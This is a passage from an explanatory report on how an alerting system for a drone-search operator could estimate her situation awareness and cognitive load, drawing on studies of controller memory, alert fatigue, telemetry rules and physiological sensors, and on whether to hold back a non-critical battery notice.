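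where s is the share of attention the event receives and v is how informative it is. Suppose the operator's awareness of the battery is 0.40 and the notice has a v of 0.8. With her full attention, the notice raises awareness to 0.88. With a quarter of it, awareness reaches only 0.52.

Awareness decays between relevant events. For illustration, its half-life might be 60 seconds when nothing else is happening and 5 seconds while the operator is processing irrelevant events. The half-lives differ because people can keep something in short-term memory by going over it in their heads, but they lose it quickly when other material occupies them.

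Suppose the operator's awareness of drone 3 is 0.90 and thirty quiet seconds pass. With a 60-second half-life, awareness falls to 0.90 × 0.5^0.5, or 0.64. An irrelevant alert then occupies her for ten seconds, during which the half-life is only 5 seconds. Two half-lives pass, so awareness falls to a quarter of 0.64, or 0.16. If those ten seconds had also been quiet, it would have fallen only to 0.57.

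Both half-lives are illustrative, and the short one affects the result far more. Doubling the quiet half-life to 120 seconds would leave awareness at 0.19 after the alert instead of 0.16. Raising the short one from 5 seconds to 20 would leave it at 0.45.

MIDAS, the NASA simulation program, models forgetting in steps instead of as a smooth curve. Hooey and colleagues set a comprehended item to drop to "detected" 5 seconds after the simulated pilot last accessed it, and to "undetected" after 300 seconds. The table compares these assumptions for an item that the operator knew fully when she last looked and that hasn't changed since.

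| Time since last look | 60-second half-life (quiet) | 5-second half-life (irrelevant events) | MIDAS | Awareness deviation (as 1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.95 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 minutes | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 | 1 |

After two minutes, then, the estimate can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on which model the designer picked.

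### Do people forget that fast?

Air traffic controllers are a good test case because they follow many changing values at once. In *The Role of Memory in Air Traffic Control* (Gronlund, Dougherty and colleagues, 1997), eighteen experienced controllers worked simulated traffic with about 13 aircraft on the radar display at a time. About every ten minutes, the researchers paused the simulation and turned the controller away from the display. The controller marked the position of every aircraft on a blank map, then answered questions about some of the aircraft at a computer. Controllers gave the correct altitude 71 percent of the time, but averaged 42 percent correct for other flight data such as speed, route and aircraft type.

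Gronlund and colleagues summarise an earlier study of three expert controllers in which the differences between items were even larger. The controllers recalled more than 90 percent of the aircraft and placed about 95 percent of them within ten nautical miles of their true positions. They recalled 28 percent of the aircraft types and 6 percent of the ground speeds.

These results are hard to reconcile with a five-second half-life for everything. Marking a dozen aircraft on a map must take at least half a minute, and with that half-life the controllers would by then have less than 2 percent of what they had known. But drawing the traffic is related to remembering it, and a controller can sometimes work out an altitude from experience rather than remember it. Mica Endsley reached a similar conclusion about freeze-and-ask questions in general, reporting from two studies that the technique "does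 not suffer from limitations of human memory". If she is right, people remember what matters to their task for longer than a five-second half-life allows, at least while they are answering questions about that task.

Poor recall also doesn't always mean fast forgetting. The three experts may never have memorised the ground speeds, since each was printed beside its aircraft on the display. The difference matters less for holding back an alert, because the operator doesn't have the number in her head either way. It matters a great deal for estimating a half-life, because someone who fits a decay curve to the answers would assume the experts had known the speeds and conclude that controllers forget them almost instantly.

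Some forgetting is also useful. Gronlund and colleagues cite V. David Hopkin's argument that a controller benefits from forgetting an aircraft's previous altitude, which might otherwise interfere with memory for the current one. Altmann and Gray build on the same idea in *Managing Attention by Preparing to Forget*. They propose that people can keep track of a changing situation only because old information decays, and that people have to prepare an item for that decay when they first take it in. The theory predicts that an item someone will use intensively for about five seconds needs an extra second of initial encoding. If so, how long the operator remembers a battery level depends partly on how long she spent reading it, which a half-life that starts at her last look doesn't account for.

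The simplest fix is to give each item its own half-life, long for a drone's position and short for its ground speed. Evidence is mixed on whether items the operator has worked on more should also get a longer half-life. The three experts recalled twice as much about aircraft they had controlled a great deal. But Gronlund and colleagues deliberately gave some aircraft three control actions or messages and others one, and found that this made little difference to what controllers remembered. The busier aircraft in the earlier study may have differed in other ways, such as being involved in a conflict.

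### Uncertainty that grows between looks

Another approach models growing uncertainty instead of fading memory. It assumes that the operator keeps a running estimate of each item and corrects it whenever she looks. Between looks she extrapolates, and her uncertainty increases at a rate that depends on how predictably the item behaves.

For an item that drifts at random, a standard formula is

uncertainty after t seconds = √(u² + q × t)

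where u is the uncertainty just after a look and q is how quickly the drift accumulates. Suppose gusts push a hovering drone up and down so that q is 1 square metre per second, and the operator has just read its height exactly. After 25 seconds her estimate has a typical error of 5 metres, and after 100 seconds, 10 metres. A battery behaves differently. If she knows that it loses between 1.5 and 2.5 points a minute, then ten minutes after a look she can still place the charge within 5 points of her best guess. This deals with a weakness of awareness deviation, which treats an operator as ignorant of changes that she could easily have predicted.

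*A Closed-Loop Model of Operator Visual Attention, Situation Awareness, and Performance* (Johnson, Duda, Sheridan and Oman, 2017) describes a model of this kind for a simulated lunar landing. The paper defines a loss of awareness as an increase in the average uncertainty of the operator's estimates. It also adds uncertainty to SEEV, the model of where people look, so that the simulated operator tends to look at instruments whose readings have become uncertain.

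A thesis by Johnson (2015) reports the experiment behind the model. Twelve people switched between automatic and manual control in a landing simulator while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. When they took over two axes from the autopilot, the share of attention they gave to the attitude indicator, which they needed for flying, rose by 14 percent, while the share they gave to the instruments for their secondary tasks fell by 5 percent. In the model, this neglect lets uncertainty build up about the items that matter less at that moment. The same happens when an operator watches one drone's video while the other drones' batteries run down.

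The model matched the average share of attention on each instrument to within 3.6 percent. Johnson compared its predictions of awareness only qualitatively with participants' spoken reports of the vehicle's state. The results are fairly good evidence that growing uncertainty influences where people look, but much weaker evidence that it measures what they know.

The operator's uncertainty can also stay low when she most needs an alert. If one of drone 3's battery cells fails, the charge may drop 30 points in a minute, but her uncertainty stays small because she still expects a steady drain. A system that used only her uncertainty would hold back the alert. But the system also has the true charge, so it can compare that with the value she would have extrapolated and detect that she is confident in a wrong estimate.

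The two approaches can work together. Extrapolation estimates what the operator would believe if she remembered her last look, and a half-life estimates whether she still remembers it. Extrapolation needs a separate model of how each item behaves, which is easy to write for a battery and much harder for a crowd on a riverbank.

### What an earlier alert does

An alert changes the operator's awareness even after she has dealt with it, and it does so in ways that pull in opposite directions.

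An alert restores the operator's awareness of its subject. If she reads a notice that drone 3 is at 30 percent, the system can record 30 as the value she knows and restart the decay in its estimate of her awareness.

The same notice also makes the operator lose awareness of everything else faster. With the illustrative half-lives of 60 seconds in quiet and 5 seconds during an irrelevant alert, a ten-second alert cuts her awareness of other items to a quarter, while ten quiet seconds would have left 89 percent. Two such alerts in a row leave a sixteenth. By this arithmetic, a notice about drone 3 reduces what she knows about drones 1, 2 and 4, and a system that counts only what she learns from the notice will send too many. The size of this loss depends on the five-second half-life and on whether the notice is irrelevant to her task. Telling her that drone 3 can't reach the east bank may help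 her remember the whole search plan.

The other drones also keep moving while she reads the notice. St. John, of Pacific Science & Engineering Group, and colleagues combined earlier models of interruption with research on how people detect change to model how people recover awareness after an interruption in a changing task. When she returns to the four drones in flight, she has to remember where she was, which is most of what returning to a static document requires. She also has to find out what has happened since, which she couldn't do from even a perfect memory of the old scene.

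There is some experimental evidence that messages compete with one another in memory over much longer periods. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) summarises a randomised trial in which clinicians received public-health messages by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week cut the odds of recalling a message's content by 41 percent. If half the recipients would otherwise have remembered the content, one more message per week would reduce that share to 37 percent.

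Finally, an alert can make people less likely to act on the next one. This effect underlies alarm fatigue, and Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for it. One is overload, in which people receive more information than they can sort and miss relevant alerts among irrelevant ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often, even if few others compete with it.

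One study used the electronic records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The data included about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to give a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. If overload made clinicians ignore alerts, those with more patients, more complicated patients, more alerts per visit or more repeated alerts should have accepted a smaller share. If desensitisation was the cause, acceptance of a newly introduced reminder should have started high and then declined.

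Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit, but the number of patients and visits made no difference. A clinician who accepted 20 percent of reminders would be expected to accept 14 percent with one more per visit and about 10 percent with two more. Acceptance was also 10 percent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The results for drug warnings were in the same direction but less certain, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of them, leaving little room for the rate to fall.

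There was little evidence of desensitisation. Only six new reminders had enough data to follow over time, and acceptance peaked early and then declined for just one of them, a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65. That decline may have had another cause, because late in the season more of those patients had probably already had the vaccine elsewhere.

Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may already have been desensitised to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that this heavy exposure may have hidden an effect. They also cite a study by Embi and Leonard in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 percent to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

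The overload figures also call for caution because they compare different clinicians rather than tracking the same clinician as reminders increased. Clinicians with more reminders per visit may have had patients for whom the reminders were less suitable. One result suggests that such hidden differences can have a strong effect. Acceptance of reminders was 91 percent higher for each additional drug warning per visit, whereas overload should lower it. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured factor, such as patients who take many medicines.

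Fatigue from repetition may not be the only reason clinicians override repeated reminders. They overrode 88 percent of the repeats for a patient when they had overridden the first reminder, and 52 percent when they had accepted it. A clinician who remembered considering a vaccine and deciding against it would also tend to override the repeat. That clinician may be fully aware of the subject and ignore the reminder because it contains no new information.

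A system should therefore estimate what the operator knows separately from how likely she is to heed an alert. If it lowered its awareness estimate every time she ignored a battery notice, the estimate would keep falling and the system would send the notice more often. The data from New York suggest that more frequent notices would make her even less likely to respond.

### Fitting the decay to a person

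*Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness* reports that spatial working memory capacity was the best predictor of awareness among novice pilots, and that its importance varied with expertise. A half-life fitted to trainees could therefore be wrong for the people who eventually use the system.

The direct way to fit a half-life is to stop a simulated mission at varying times after the operator last looked at an item, ask her for the value she last saw, and find the half-life that best matches her answers. This takes many questions. Suppose researchers ask her forty times about values she read a minute earlier, and she gets half of them right. The best estimate of her half-life is 60 seconds, but the plausible range runs from about 40 to 100 seconds. This estimate covers only one person, one kind of item and one level of distraction, and it assumes that she took in every value and never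 guessed.

Watching what people do might be quicker. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) developed a method that uses only a person's actions to infer how fast they forget. They tested it on simulated users in a T-shaped maze. The user has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, remember it, and walk to the arm of the maze that holds the same object. At every step, the user has a fixed probability θ of forgetting each stored sighting of the object.

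Each simulated user had learned to do as well as its memory allowed. With perfect memory (θ = 0), the user glanced at the object and went straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, it looked at the object several times first, which helps because the chance that at least one sighting survives a step is 94 percent with three sightings and 60 percent with one. At θ = 0.7, it walked towards the junction, forgot what it had seen, and went back to check. At θ = 1, it picked an arm at random without looking at the object.

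The method estimates θ from the user's actions. For each of a set of candidate values, it simulates many versions of what the user might currently remember. Whenever the user acts, it calculates how likely that action would be under every version and gives more weight to the candidates that made the action more likely. Going back to check, for example, counts as evidence against θ = 0. The average error in the estimate of θ had fallen by 90 percent after 45 steps and was 0.009 after 100. Along the way, the method sometimes could not distinguish between values such as 0.4 and 0.6, because users with different memories can behave alike.

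These results are very good, but the conditions were very favourable. The software was given the maze, the user's goal and the form of the memory process, and had to find only one number. No one has specified for it how real people forget, and Zhu and colleagues say their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

In a control room, an operator may recheck a reading because she has forgotten it or because it may be out of date. Suppose she opens drone 3's battery panel 40 seconds after she last read it. If she reopens the panel only when she has forgotten the figure, she is more than four times as likely to do so with a memory half-life of 60 seconds as with one of five minutes. But she may remember the figure and want a newer one. The maze avoids this ambiguity because the object never changes. A live system could imitate the maze by tracking how often she rechecks things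 that stay the same, such as each drone's assigned sector, since rechecking those is better evidence that she forgot.

The half-life is a guess until someone fits it to data, and a bad guess affects some uses of the awareness estimate more than others. Suppose the system holds notices while awareness is above 0.5. Starting at 0.90, awareness falls to 0.5 after 51 seconds if the half-life is 60 seconds, after 102 seconds if it is 120, and after 4 seconds if it is 5. Any error in the half-life changes the timing by the same factor, so a fixed threshold is hard to justify.

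Ranking items by estimated awareness is safer than comparing each estimate with a threshold. If several unchanged items have the same half-life and the operator knew them equally well when she last looked, the one she has gone longest without checking ranks lowest, whatever the half-life is. A system could therefore use the ranking to choose which of three waiting notices to show first, even with a poor guess at the half-life. The ranking becomes unreliable when items fade from memory at different rates, as altitudes and ground speeds probably do. If the system must use a threshold, the sensible guess is a short half-life for anything she would suffer from not knowing, because if the guess is too short, she gets a notice about something she still remembers.

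## How can a system estimate the operator's cognitive load?

Cognitive load can change within seconds. The operator's load jumps when drone 2 reports a shape in the water and drops once she rejects the sighting, so an estimate from a minute ago may already be wrong. A system can estimate her load from her current tasks, the machine's telemetry, her behaviour, and sensors on her body.

In *Modeling Pilot State in Next Generation Aircraft Alert Systems*, Carlin, Alexander and Schurr list the qualities that earlier researchers wanted in a measure of cognitive load. It should rise and fall with the demands of the work, show which demand is responsible, respond only to load, give consistent results and add no load of its own. None of the four sources has all of these qualities.

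| Source | Example | Delay | Intrusiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in hand | Drone 2 is waiting for her judgment | None; planned work shows up in advance | None | Depends on ratings that designers enter by hand |
| Telemetry | Three drones are flying close together | None for an emergency, up to an hour for some rules | None | Untested for the submarine rules described below |
| Behaviour | She takes 12 seconds to answer a prompt instead of 4 | Appears after load has affected her work | Little | Separates very easy from very hard work on average |
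| Body sensors | Her pupils widen | About 1 second for pupils, 30 seconds for heart signals | Glasses, straps or caps | Fair to good on people the software has trained on, modest on new people |

### Tasks in hand

Carlin and colleagues describe a load score for ALARMS (ALerting And Reasoning Management System), a cockpit alerting system that the company Aptima was developing under NASA's supervision. The score is a weighted sum:

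workload = α × ME + β × TD + γ × TP

Mental effort (ME) could come from a questionnaire such as NASA-TLX or from heart and brain signals. Task demands (TD) are the number and complexity of the pilot's tasks. Task performance (TP) refers to errors in flying, navigation and communication. In the working version, a designer sets each factor to low, medium or high on a screen and types in the three weights. A "high" setting for performance means performance that indicates high load.

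Both published examples set all the weights to 1.0. If low counts as 0, medium as 0.5 and high as 1, the first example scores 0 because all three factors are low. In the second example, the aircraft is landing, with effort and performance set to high and demands to medium, so the score is 2.5 out of 3.

ALARMS then uses the score to predict how well and how quickly the pilot will respond to a hazard. If the pilot gets the least automated help, going from low to high load halves the expected quality of the response and doubles the expected time. With the most help, quality falls by only 5 percent and time rises by only 5 percent. Carlin and colleagues chose these figures by hand too, and the ALARMS planner uses them to decide how much help to give.

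Such a sum can give the same score to operators in very different states. Suppose one operator has a high task load but works calmly and makes no mistakes, while another has little to do but makes many mistakes because she is tired. With equal weights, both score 1 out of 3. If the designer triples the weight on task demands, the first scores 3 out of 5 and the second 1 out of 5. Which operator counts as busy depends on the weights, and the ALARMS work doesn't show which weights are right. The researchers tested the score only in software, by changing the settings and checking that the planner's output changed.

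The three factors also overlap. An extra task immediately raises demands, then effort, and eventually errors, so the sum can count one event three times. The task count can also understate load. Carlin and colleagues point out that switching between tasks adds load of its own, so two tasks together load a pilot more than their separate complexities would suggest.

More detailed task models estimate load moment by moment. Giolando and Adams (2025), in *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, used IMPRINT Pro, a tool for modelling human performance, for an experiment in which 64 people supervised a simulated aircraft. The researchers varied how often a warning light or gauge needed attention, from once in seven and a half minutes in the easiest condition to fifteen times a minute in the hardest. The tool turned the task schedule into a continuous load curve, and the researchers trained their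 software to match that curve because they had no direct measurement of load. Researchers often have this problem, because they can't check a load estimate against a right answer as they can check an operator's awareness of, for example, a battery level.

A list of tasks is easy to maintain and can show upcoming work. If drone 4 will reach the end of its search leg in 40 seconds and need a new route, the system can expect the operator's load to rise then. But the list contains only work that the software assigns, so it would miss a phone call from the rescue boat or a colleague asking for directions.

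### Telemetry

Telemetry can capture some of the demands that a task list leaves out. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose estimating an operator's load aboard a submarine entirely from data the boat already records, using rules that rate the load as low, medium or high. The operator is a fire control technician, who tracks other vessels and plans weapon use. In the proposal, the technician also watches a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand networked devices.

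| Telemetry | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | Torpedo in the water, person overboard, weapon powered or countermeasures display active | | |
| Depth | Periscope depth, or travelling on the surface | Surfaced for communications, or at the dock | Deep |
| Tracked contacts | More than 15 | 5 to 15 | Fewer than 5, or all beyond about 3 nautical miles |
| Manoeuvres | Three or more in the past hour | | |
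| Hull openings | Torpedo tube or dry deck shelter open | | |
| Training | | | Training displays or simulated data active |

Conklin and colleagues left out signals that are poor indicators of load, such as routine displays and navigation, which look much the same whether the crew is busy or not. They also excluded the volume of non-cyber alerts and the rate at which displays change, because an attacker might be able to influence them. If a flood of alerts counted as high load, an intruder could trigger one and cause the system to hold back the alert that would reveal the intrusion. The paper is inconsistent on this point, because a later passage lists alert volume as an input to the operator's estimated capacity.

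They also kept communications activity out of the load estimate and used it to estimate how exposed the boat is to a cyberattack. The two estimates can move in opposite directions. Load is low during a routine communications session, which opens a connection to the outside, and very high when the boat is evading a torpedo with no connection open. The rule for passing on alerts uses both estimates.

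This approach is appealing because operators don't have to wear sensors and nothing needs adjusting when the shift changes. But nobody has yet compared the ratings with how well technicians work. Conklin and colleagues describe the rules as candidates that need calibration, and treat the link between telemetry and human performance as a hypothesis to test.

Whoever calibrates the estimate would have to settle several details. Twenty contacts all five miles away count as high by number and low by distance. A boat running deep with 16 contacts nearby gets a low rating from one rule and a high rating from another, and only the emergency rule clearly determines the result by itself. The manoeuvre rule resets slowly. If the boat makes three turns in ten minutes and then holds its course, the rating stays high for another 50 minutes. The estimate also describes the whole control room, so a technician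 with nothing to do in a busy room would get a high rating.

The contact thresholds are especially questionable. In the study of delivery-drone pilots described earlier, estimated workload did not detectably rise with the number of active drones under normal conditions. Researchers could test the 15-contact threshold by planting known problems in the alert queue during exercises and checking whether technicians miss more of them above 15 contacts than below.

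### Behaviour

An operator's response times, errors and backlog show how she is coping with all the demands on her attention, including those missing from the task list, such as a phone call. Backlog can show that she is falling behind even when each response looks normal. If requests arrive at three a minute and she clears two a minute, the queue grows by one a minute. A growing queue isn't enough to establish high cognitive load, however, because it would also grow if she had left her desk.

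*Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment* (Odoh, Landowska and colleagues, 2024) compared behaviour with body sensors as measures of workload. Thirty-five people used one robot arm to control another behind a curtain, moving a ring along a wire without letting the two touch. Meanwhile, they listened to spoken digits and said whether each one matched the digit one, two or three places earlier. In the easiest version, they said "yes" to every digit. In other trials, they did the digit task without the robot.

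People moved the remote arm 15 percent more slowly on average during the hardest version of the digit task than during the easiest, and the arm's average power fell by 25 percent. Pulse rate and skin conductance differed slightly between trials with and without the robot but did not change with the digit task. Near-infrared brain imaging distinguished some levels of the digit task when people did it alone, but not while they were also controlling the robot, which is when a real system would need it.

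Errors on the wire task didn't change reliably, probably because participants slowed down to avoid them. A system that counted only errors would have missed the rise in load. But one minute's speed is a weak signal of load. The gap in average speed was about 0.36 standard deviations, so if speeds follow a bell curve, software that used one minute's speed to guess "easy" or "hard" would be right about 57 percent of the time. Comparing each person with their own usual speed should be more accurate.

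Behaviour also reveals overload only once the operator's work has begun to suffer, and supervision often produces little behaviour to measure. If she has touched nothing for three minutes, she may be idle or absorbed in drone 2's video. Holding back alerts leaves even less to measure, because the system can't time her response to an alert it withholds.

### What body sensors respond to

Body sensors can take readings even when the operator does nothing, but none measures cognitive load directly. In *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts*, Alsanousi and Prabhu (2026) reviewed 37 recent studies and reviews and found that the signals closest to brain activity are the hardest to record at work.

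**Pupil size.** Pupils widen with arousal and effortful attention. Across studies of educational tasks, the standardised difference in pupil size between hard and easy tasks was 0.72. If readings follow a bell curve, one from a hard task would exceed one from an easy task a little under 70 percent of the time. Pupils also widen in dim light, so a glance from a bright map to a dark video can look like a rise in load.

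**Heart-rate variability.** The time between heartbeats varies. Under mental demand, the nerves that slow the heart become less active, the pulse usually rises and the gaps between beats become more even. Exercise, heat, breathing and emotion have similar effects. In a driving-simulator study of 892 people, heart rate distinguished levels of mental load better than variability did.

**EEG** records the brain's electrical rhythms through electrodes on the scalp. Theta waves (about 4 to 8 cycles a second) grow stronger towards the front of the head as working memory fills. Alsanousi and Prabhu consider this the best-supported brain measure of load, with a standardised difference of 0.68 across studies. Muscle activity and head movement produce electrical noise at the same frequencies.

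**Near-infrared brain imaging** shines light through the forehead to measure how much oxygen the blood beneath is carrying. Demanding work usually raises oxygenated blood in the prefrontal regions used for working memory and control. Head movement and thick hair interfere with the reading, and the response may decline at very high load.

Skin conductance is easy to record from a wristband, but it rises with sweating from any cause, including stress and warm rooms.

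The signals also take different amounts of time to measure. In *The eyes and hearts of UAV pilots*, a study of drone pilots, Duval, Paas and colleagues (2022) processed pupil size in one-second windows and heart signals in 30-second windows. They subtracted a resting pupil size, recorded for at least 30 seconds beforehand, and had each pilot look for ten seconds at every object they would later watch, to allow for differences in brightness. If an operator has 40 seconds to judge a sighting, a 30-second heart reading would include data from before the sighting until only ten seconds remained.

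### How accurate are body sensors?

Published accuracy figures range from almost perfect to barely better than guessing, and much of the difference comes from whether researchers tested the software on the people it learned from or on new people. For example, if software learns from someone whose heart beats 60 times a minute when she is relaxed and 75 when she is busy, it may judge a person whose heart beats at 75 all day to be busy even when he is relaxed.

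*Benchmarking Multimodal Workload Classification* (Booth, Mehmood and Zeinali, 2026) measured this difference by running the same software under several kinds of test. Participants did mental arithmetic while the researchers recorded their EEG, heart and pupil signals, and the software had to distinguish rest, easy sums and hard sums. Its best balanced accuracy (the average success rate across the three classes) was 0.635 on people whose data it had trained on and 0.500 on new people.

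Cutting each six-second recording into three overlapping pieces raised the best score on familiar people to 0.718, but the average score on unfamiliar people fell slightly. Overlapping pieces share data, so a test piece can closely resemble one the software has already seen.

In *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested wearable sensors on 35 pilots in real aircraft. The pilots wore a chest strap and a wristband during a take-off, a steep turn, a stall and a landing, and rated their workload from 0 to 10 after each. The software had to predict whether each rating was higher or lower than expected for that pilot and manoeuvre. For example, landings were rated 5.57 on average, compared with 4.89 across all manoeuvres, so a pilot whose ratings averaged 5 would be expected to rate a landing about 5.7, and a rating of 7 would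 count as high.

The best F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.79 when pieces of the same flight segment could appear in both training and testing. It fell to 0.60 on pilots the software had never seen, and to 0.39 on familiar pilots when a whole manoeuvre was held out from training. The 0.39 is unstable because each pilot supplied only four segments, but it suggests that much of the 0.79 came from recognising the segment. Xu and colleagues also prepared their tests using ratings and sensor data from the whole flight, so the results describe analysis after landing, and a live system might do worse.

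Average accuracy also hides large differences between people. In *Synheart Capacity* (2026), software was trained to detect stress from the wearable signals of 20 people and tested on a 21st. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.70, but individual results ranged from 0.51, about the level of chance, to 0.98.

| Setting | Measure | Familiar people | New people | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in a laboratory | Balanced accuracy, three levels | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
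| Wearable signals, effort | Balanced accuracy, two levels | | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Real flight | F1, two levels | 0.79, or 0.39 in the stricter test | 0.60 | About 0.50 |
| One person's daily life | AUC, high or low effort | 0.63 | | 0.50 |

The last row comes from *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, a review that describes more than 90 hours of skin-conductance recordings from one person during classes and free time. AUC is the chance that the software ranks a random high-effort moment above a random low-effort one. The same review cites a study that used heart, breathing and skin signals to distinguish high from low workload in drivers with 95 percent accuracy. That study used ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, which can put one driver's data in both the training and test sets.

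An operator who wears the same sensors every day could supply her own training data, so results for people the system was trained on are more relevant to a control room than to a clinic that sees new patients. But she would have to rate her load during many shifts and give her employer a continuous record of her heartbeat. Developers would also have to test the system on a later shift, rather than on data held out from an earlier one.

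### Why one number can mislead

Suppose one operator is studying drone 2's video in silence, while another is looking at a map with little activity and taking instructions from the rescue boat by radio. A system that uses a single load score might rate both at 0.5. A spoken notice would suit the first operator but interrupt the second, while a notice on the map would suit the second but interrupt the first.

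*Workload*, a briefing note from the Operator's Guide to Human Factors in Aviation (OGHFA), explains this with multiple resource theory. Tasks that use different mental resources, such as seeing and hearing, interfere with each other less than tasks that use the same one, as long as the total workload is not excessive. For example, it is often easier to detect a sound while looking at something than to pick out two competing sounds.

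Some systems therefore estimate several kinds of load. The VACP model, a traditional division, splits load into visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor parts, the last covering movement and speech. Giolando and Adams use seven parts: cognitive, visual, auditory, speech, gross motor, fine motor and tactile. According to *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025), most algorithms still estimate only the cognitive part. *SAHRTA* (2020), an adaptive system for people supervising robots, is an exception. It uses separate estimates of visual, auditory and speech load to choose between a visual and a spoken message.

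The separate estimates also help with forecasting. Giolando and Adams predicted load one, two and four minutes ahead, and counted a forecast as acceptable if it correlated with the task model at 0.5 or more. To forecast overall load two minutes ahead, the software needed four minutes of history when it used only past overall load, but 30 seconds when it used all seven components. Both versions did better than assuming load would stay the same. The experiment changed the task rate only every seven and a half minutes, which probably made forecasting easier than it would be in a search where a sighting can come at any moment.

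Cognitive load also depends on experience. Giolando and Adams define workload as task demands divided by the person's available resources, so the same tasks can overload a novice and leave an expert with spare capacity. A novice judging the sighting may have to keep in mind all four chunks counted earlier, while an expert may need only two because they combine the shape, its distance from the bank and the boat's position into one familiar pattern, a swimmer drifting towards a boat. Task lists and telemetry rules give both people the same score unless the designer corrects for experience. Behaviour and body sensors can reflect the difference, but only if the system compares each person with their own normal readings. Most participants in the experiment by Odoh and colleagues were students and staff with little experience of remote control, and the researchers caution that experts might respond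 differently.

*Hybrid deep learning for mental workload classification using EEG* notes that low workload can bring boredom and reduced vigilance, so a low score is not always good. An operator whose drones have flown straight for forty minutes has plenty of capacity for a notice but may be slow to see it. A system that treated lower load as always better would rate her as most attentive.

Prefrontal activity can fall when work becomes overwhelming, so a low reading may come from someone with nothing to do or from someone who has stopped coping. Odoh and colleagues also found that when people did the digit task without the robot, saying "yes" to every digit produced a stronger brain response than the slightly harder version. The researchers suspect that people's minds wandered during the easiest task. The number of open tasks can help distinguish boredom from overload, since a bored operator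 rarely has many requests waiting.

### Using a probability for each level

With evidence this weak, a system should store a probability for each level of load instead of choosing a single level. The starting probabilities matter because overload can be rare. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), an algorithm classified supervisors as overloaded in 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates. If that were the true rate, a detector that was right 90 percent of the time, whether or not the supervisor was overloaded, would be wrong about 77 percent of the times it reported overload.

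The operator's current tasks give a better starting point for the estimate than an overall average. Suppose, using invented figures, that when a sighting is open, her load is low 10 percent of the time, moderate 40 percent and high 50 percent. She then takes unusually long to answer a routine prompt. Slow answers are common at high load, but they also happen when she is bored. The system can use the slow answer to update the three probabilities with the same Bayesian method it can use for awareness.

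| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slow answer | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a slow answer at this level | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| After the slow answer | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

The system could also use a body sensor that reports whether load is high and is right 60 percent of the time, roughly the accuracy that Xu and colleagues found on new pilots. A report of high load would raise the probability of high load from 0.78 to 0.84, and a report that load is not high would lower it to 0.70. With a sensor that is right 90 percent of the time, those probabilities would be 0.97 and 0.28. A designer who entered a laboratory accuracy of 90 percent for a sensor that is right 60 percent of the time on this operator would therefore make the system far too confident.

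Adding more sensors can cause the same problem. Heart rate and skin conductance both rise when the operator is startled, so a system that treated them as independent evidence would count the same reaction twice. Alsanousi and Prabhu recommend combining signals with different sources of interference, such as pupil size, which depends on light, and heart rate, which does not.

The system can use these probabilities in later calculations. Suppose a battery notice occupies her for 3 seconds at low load, 4 at moderate load and 12 at high load, when she has to find her place in the video again. With probabilities of 0.07, 0.09 and 0.84, the expected time is 10.7 seconds. If the system kept only the label "high", it would use 12 seconds whether the probability of high load was 0.51 or 0.99.

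The probabilities also need to change when no new evidence arrives, which a stored label of "high" would not do. If high load has a 20 percent chance of ending in any ten-second period and a 5 percent chance of starting, the estimated probability of high load drops from 0.84 to 0.68 after ten seconds, 0.56 after twenty and 0.31 after a minute.

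## How does cognitive load lower the priority of a non-critical alert?

Once the system has estimated the probability that the operator is busy, it needs a rule to turn that estimate into a decision about the battery notice. The simplest rule ignores her load and limits how many alerts the display can hold.

In Drone Response, Cleland-Huang and colleagues show essential alerts first, then add alerts ranked 1 to 5 until the total reaches a maximum. Suppose the maximum is six, rank 1 is the most important, and two essential alerts are showing. Five ranked alerts are waiting: one of rank 1, two of rank 2, one of rank 3, and drone 3's battery notice at rank 4. The first four fill the display, so the battery notice is held back. If a third essential alert arrives, it replaces the rank 3 alert.

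With a cap, the notice would appear at once on a quiet display but wait while several drones were reporting faults. A fixed cap therefore responds to one source of load, the alerts themselves, which can add a lot of load. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) found that median workload ratings rose from 66–72.5 to 84.5–86 when several drone events came at once.

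The cap doesn't account for any other source of load. If only two alerts are showing while the operator studies drone 2's video, the list has room for four more, so the battery notice appears during the sighting. The software also manages alerts separately for each open view, so an operator with two views open could have two full lists.

### Moving the limit with load

A system could lower the cap on alerts when the operator is busy. If the cap were three instead of six, the two essential alerts would leave room for only one ranked alert, and the system would hold back the battery notice.

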